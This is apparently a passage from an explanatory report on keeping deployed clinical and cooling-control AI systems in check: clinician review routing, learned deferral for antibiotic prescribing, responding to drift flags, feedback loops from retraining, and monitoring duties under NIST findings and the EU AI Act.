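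The review route is riskier than BCOOLER's fallback, which returns control to a procedure that engineers trust when there is no acceptable action. If a clinician doesn't respond to the chronic-disease agent's proposal, the proposal takes effect. If a clinician receives 40 proposals a day and has no time to read four of them, four patients get a medication change that nobody has checked. Singh and colleagues want to prevent patients from staying on inadequate treatment because nobody acts. That harm is real, but a reminder or a second clinician could address it without treating silence as approval.

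Singh and colleagues expect decisions to move toward automatic execution as the agent builds up a good record. How quickly this should happen depends on how serious an error would be. After 100 decisions without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. The record should also count the agent's original proposals, before clinicians corrected them, or the agent will look safer than it is.

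None of this routing has been tested. The researchers estimate that at least 70% of routine scheduling and outreach could run automatically, but they leave checking this to a future deployment. They did use simulated patients to test a way of learning treatment decisions that gives more weight to clinicians whose patients do well. The best version brought diabetes under control in 42% of patients, compared with 27% for the simulated clinicians.

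The results don't support the researchers' claim that the weighting produced this gain. Unlike the unweighted version, the best version also used a reward based only on the final outcome. With the same reward, weighting raised the share of patients with controlled diabetes from 16% to 17%, but the share with controlled blood pressure fell from 14% to 12%. The published table has no unweighted version with the final-outcome reward, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

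### Learning when to defer

The routing proposal relies on thresholds that people set. A system can also use past cases to learn when a doctor is likely to do better. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) tests this for antibiotics, using 15,806 samples from women with urinary tract infections in Boston.

Doctors have to prescribe an antibiotic before laboratory results show which ones will work. The laboratory later tests the bacteria against several antibiotics, not just the one the doctor chose, so the researchers could see whether each of four would have worked. The sepsis and lending records described earlier don't show what would have happened under the alternatives.

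A good choice should work, and it should avoid second-line antibiotics where possible, because heavy use of these makes resistance more common. In the deferral experiment, the researchers combined the two aims into these rewards:

| Antibiotic | Bacteria susceptible | Bacteria resistant |
|---|---|---|
| First-line | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Second-line | 0.92 | 0 |

They then added deferral as a fifth possible action, with the reward

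r(defer) = r(a) + λ,

where a is the drug the doctor chose and λ is a bonus for leaving the decision to the doctor. Suppose the doctor chose a second-line drug that worked, but a first-line drug would have worked too. With λ = 0.05, deferral earns 0.97, so the system does better by recommending the first-line drug and earning 1.00. With λ = 0.10, deferral earns 1.02 and becomes the better choice. A larger λ therefore leaves more of the doctors' smaller mistakes alone.

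For a new patient, it isn't yet known which drug the doctor will choose or which ones will work, so the system has to learn to predict the reward from the patient's history. If doctors' choices for similar patients have an average reward of 0.85 and the best drug has one of 0.88, the system should defer when λ is above 0.03.

Boominathan and colleagues trained the system on samples from 2007 to 2013 and tested it on 3,941 from 2014 to 2016. They compared it with the doctors only on cases where it did not defer.

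| Share of cases deferred | Reduction in ineffective prescriptions | Reduction in second-line use |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.0 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| 85% | 3.1 percentage points | 29 percentage points |

The system evidently learned to find cases in which doctors did badly. But it avoided fewer ineffective prescriptions in total at the higher deferral rate, because it decided far fewer cases. It avoided about 43 in about 2,170 decisions at a 45% deferral rate, and 18 in about 590 at 85%. A hospital whose doctors will read only a few recommendations may still prefer the higher rate, since each recommendation is more likely to help.

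These results come from old records, so they don't show whether doctors would accept the advice. They also measure resistance in the laboratory, not whether the patients recovered.

Learned deferral can go out of date because it depends on how doctors behaved in the past. Doctors' use of nitrofurantoin, a first-line drug, rose from 16% of prescriptions in the training years to 35% in the test years. The system still did better than the doctors on the cases it chose, but its deferral decisions were based partly on habits the doctors had since changed. For a new kind of patient, it has no record of how well the doctors or the drugs would do, so a hospital would still need a separate check for unfamiliar cases.

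### Responding to a system-wide flag

Deferral deals with one case at a time. If the whole system may be out of date, the people in charge first have to decide whether to keep using it while they investigate. Let q be the probability that the flag is right, H the daily harm from using a stale system, and B the daily benefit from using a sound one, both compared with the fallback. Switching to the fallback is better when

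q H > (1 − q) B.

In the earlier weekly-check example, about one flag in seven was correct. At that rate, pausing the system makes sense only if using a stale system for a day does more than six times as much harm as using a sound one does good. A cooling controller easily meets this condition, because a day on the ordinary rules uses some extra electricity, while overheated servers could fail. A system whose fallback is an overworked doctor may not meet it.

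Operators should investigate a flag before changing the model, because the fault may be in the data. Luo and colleagues found sensors that were stuck on one value and others whose units differed from those of the limits. A model retrained on such data learns the fault, then fails again when someone repairs the sensor.

If the data are sound, the hospital next decides how much of the model to change. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes testing procedures that recommend an update, from simple recalibration to full retraining. The choice depends partly on how many new outcomes are available. With 300 new cases, 60 of which had the outcome, a hospital can estimate one or two numbers for recalibration fairly well. Retraining a model with 90 inputs on the same cases would mostly fit chance variation. But recalibration can't repair a model that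 ranks patients badly, so a hospital with such a model and few new cases may have to wait for more data.

The hospital can run the new version alongside the old one or the fallback while hiding its outputs from staff. This shows whether its predictions match what happens, without exposing patients to its mistakes. The test is less informative for a system that recommends treatments, because the outcomes result from the treatments doctors chose, which may differ from those the system recommended. If no version is good enough, the hospital can leave the system off. It should decide beforehand what evidence would justify turning the system back on, so that people don't do so merely because they have stopped thinking about the problem.

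### When there is nothing to retrain on

Challen and colleagues point out that clinicians tend to become more cautious in unfamiliar situations, while a machine-learning system can keep making confident mistakes. In their example of the withdrawn drug, retraining can't help at first because no outcomes exist yet for its replacement.

Suppose 20 patients a week start the new drug and the outcome is survival after 90 days. The first outcomes arrive after 13 weeks, and 200 are available after about 23. Even then, if 10% of these patients have died, the margin of error on that death rate is about four percentage points. BCOOLER gains about 300 new records a day, and the effects of its choices can be measured within 15 minutes, so daily retraining suits it much better than the chronic-disease agent.

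However, the hospital doesn't need data to prohibit the old drug. It can immediately remove the drug from the system's options by adding a fixed limit like those in BCOOLER. The system still can't determine which replacement is best, so it should defer those cases to doctors, who can use trial results and guidelines that are missing from its training data.

### Retraining on the system's own effects

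When new outcomes do arrive, the system may have influenced them. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* notes that a new algorithm can change medical practice, so that later data no longer resemble the algorithm's training data.

A hypothetical sepsis model alerts doctors when a patient's predicted risk is 25% or more. Of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 40%, 40 would develop sepsis without an alert. Because of the alerts, doctors treat these patients early, and only 20 develop it. The hospital's monitor now shows half as many correct alerts as before, and it flags the model for overestimating risk. If the hospital retrains the model on these outcomes, the predicted risk for these patients falls to 20% and the alerts stop. Doctors then no longer treat them early, and the number who develop sepsis returns to 40 in every 100.

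BCOOLER avoids this error although it trains on data it produced. Its model includes the settings, so it learns what happened under each one. The sepsis model predicts risk without accounting for the treatment that follows the alert. Recording that treatment would help, but doctors probably treat some patients sooner than others for reasons that aren't in the records. A more reliable method is to hide the alerts for a random group of patients and see how many develop sepsis. This is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alerts save lives, so the best time to do it is when the hospital introduces them.

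Retraining on doctors' reactions can also make a system stop giving good recommendations. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the routing proposal, describes a system that recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that keeps people with heart failure out of hospital. In the paper's hypothetical example, 35 of 50 primary-care doctors reject the recommendation because they have never started a patient on the drug. If the system treats each rejection as evidence of a bad recommendation, it will stop recommending the drug, even though the drug would help.

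The paper proposes estimating how capable each clinician is and giving less weight to rejections by those with little experience. That could correct the error, but it could also lead the system to discount a rejection by an inexperienced doctor who has noticed something important. For instance, a patient may have told the doctor that she doesn't take her tablets, a fact missing from her record. Asking doctors for a reason when they reject an important recommendation would identify some of these cases, but it would also give them more work.

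The reverse error can also occur if an action goes ahead because nobody responded and the log records it as approved by a clinician. The next version would then treat the lack of a response as a precedent. The log should therefore distinguish between actions a clinician chose, actions a clinician approved and actions no clinician looked at.

### Who has to monitor the system

In the BCOOLER tests, it was clear who could stop the system and who had to turn it back on. Many organizations have not yet settled such questions. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), the US standards agency NIST reports on three workshops with AI specialists from government, companies and universities, and on a review of 87 papers.

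The NIST report, published in March 2026, lists detecting drift and declining performance among the known obstacles to monitoring. One participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Others mentioned the lack of reliable labels and of agreed baselines and thresholds. Some pointed out that it is often unclear what to do when a monitor finds an anomaly.

The report's participants disagreed or were unsure about who should monitor a system, who should fix a problem and who has the authority to act on a finding. Rao and colleagues collected these views but did not measure how common each problem is, and they focused mainly on generative AI. Their report is good evidence that specialists lack agreed methods, but it doesn't give organizations a procedure to follow. US bank guidance is more definite on one point, that a bank should check the models it buys from others.

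The EU's AI Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, its main monitoring duties are as follows:

- The provider has to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan (Article 72).
- The deployer has to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If its use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer has to suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities (Article 26).
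- The provider has to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them (Article 73).

Article 15 also covers systems that continue to learn in use. Their developers have to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, a feedback loop that can occur when a model retrains on data its own outputs have affected. The Act doesn't specify a statistical test for drift or an acceptable detection delay.

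These duties do not apply yet. The EU planned to introduce most of them in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including scoring individuals' credit but not detecting financial fraud. The later date applies to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as many medical devices.
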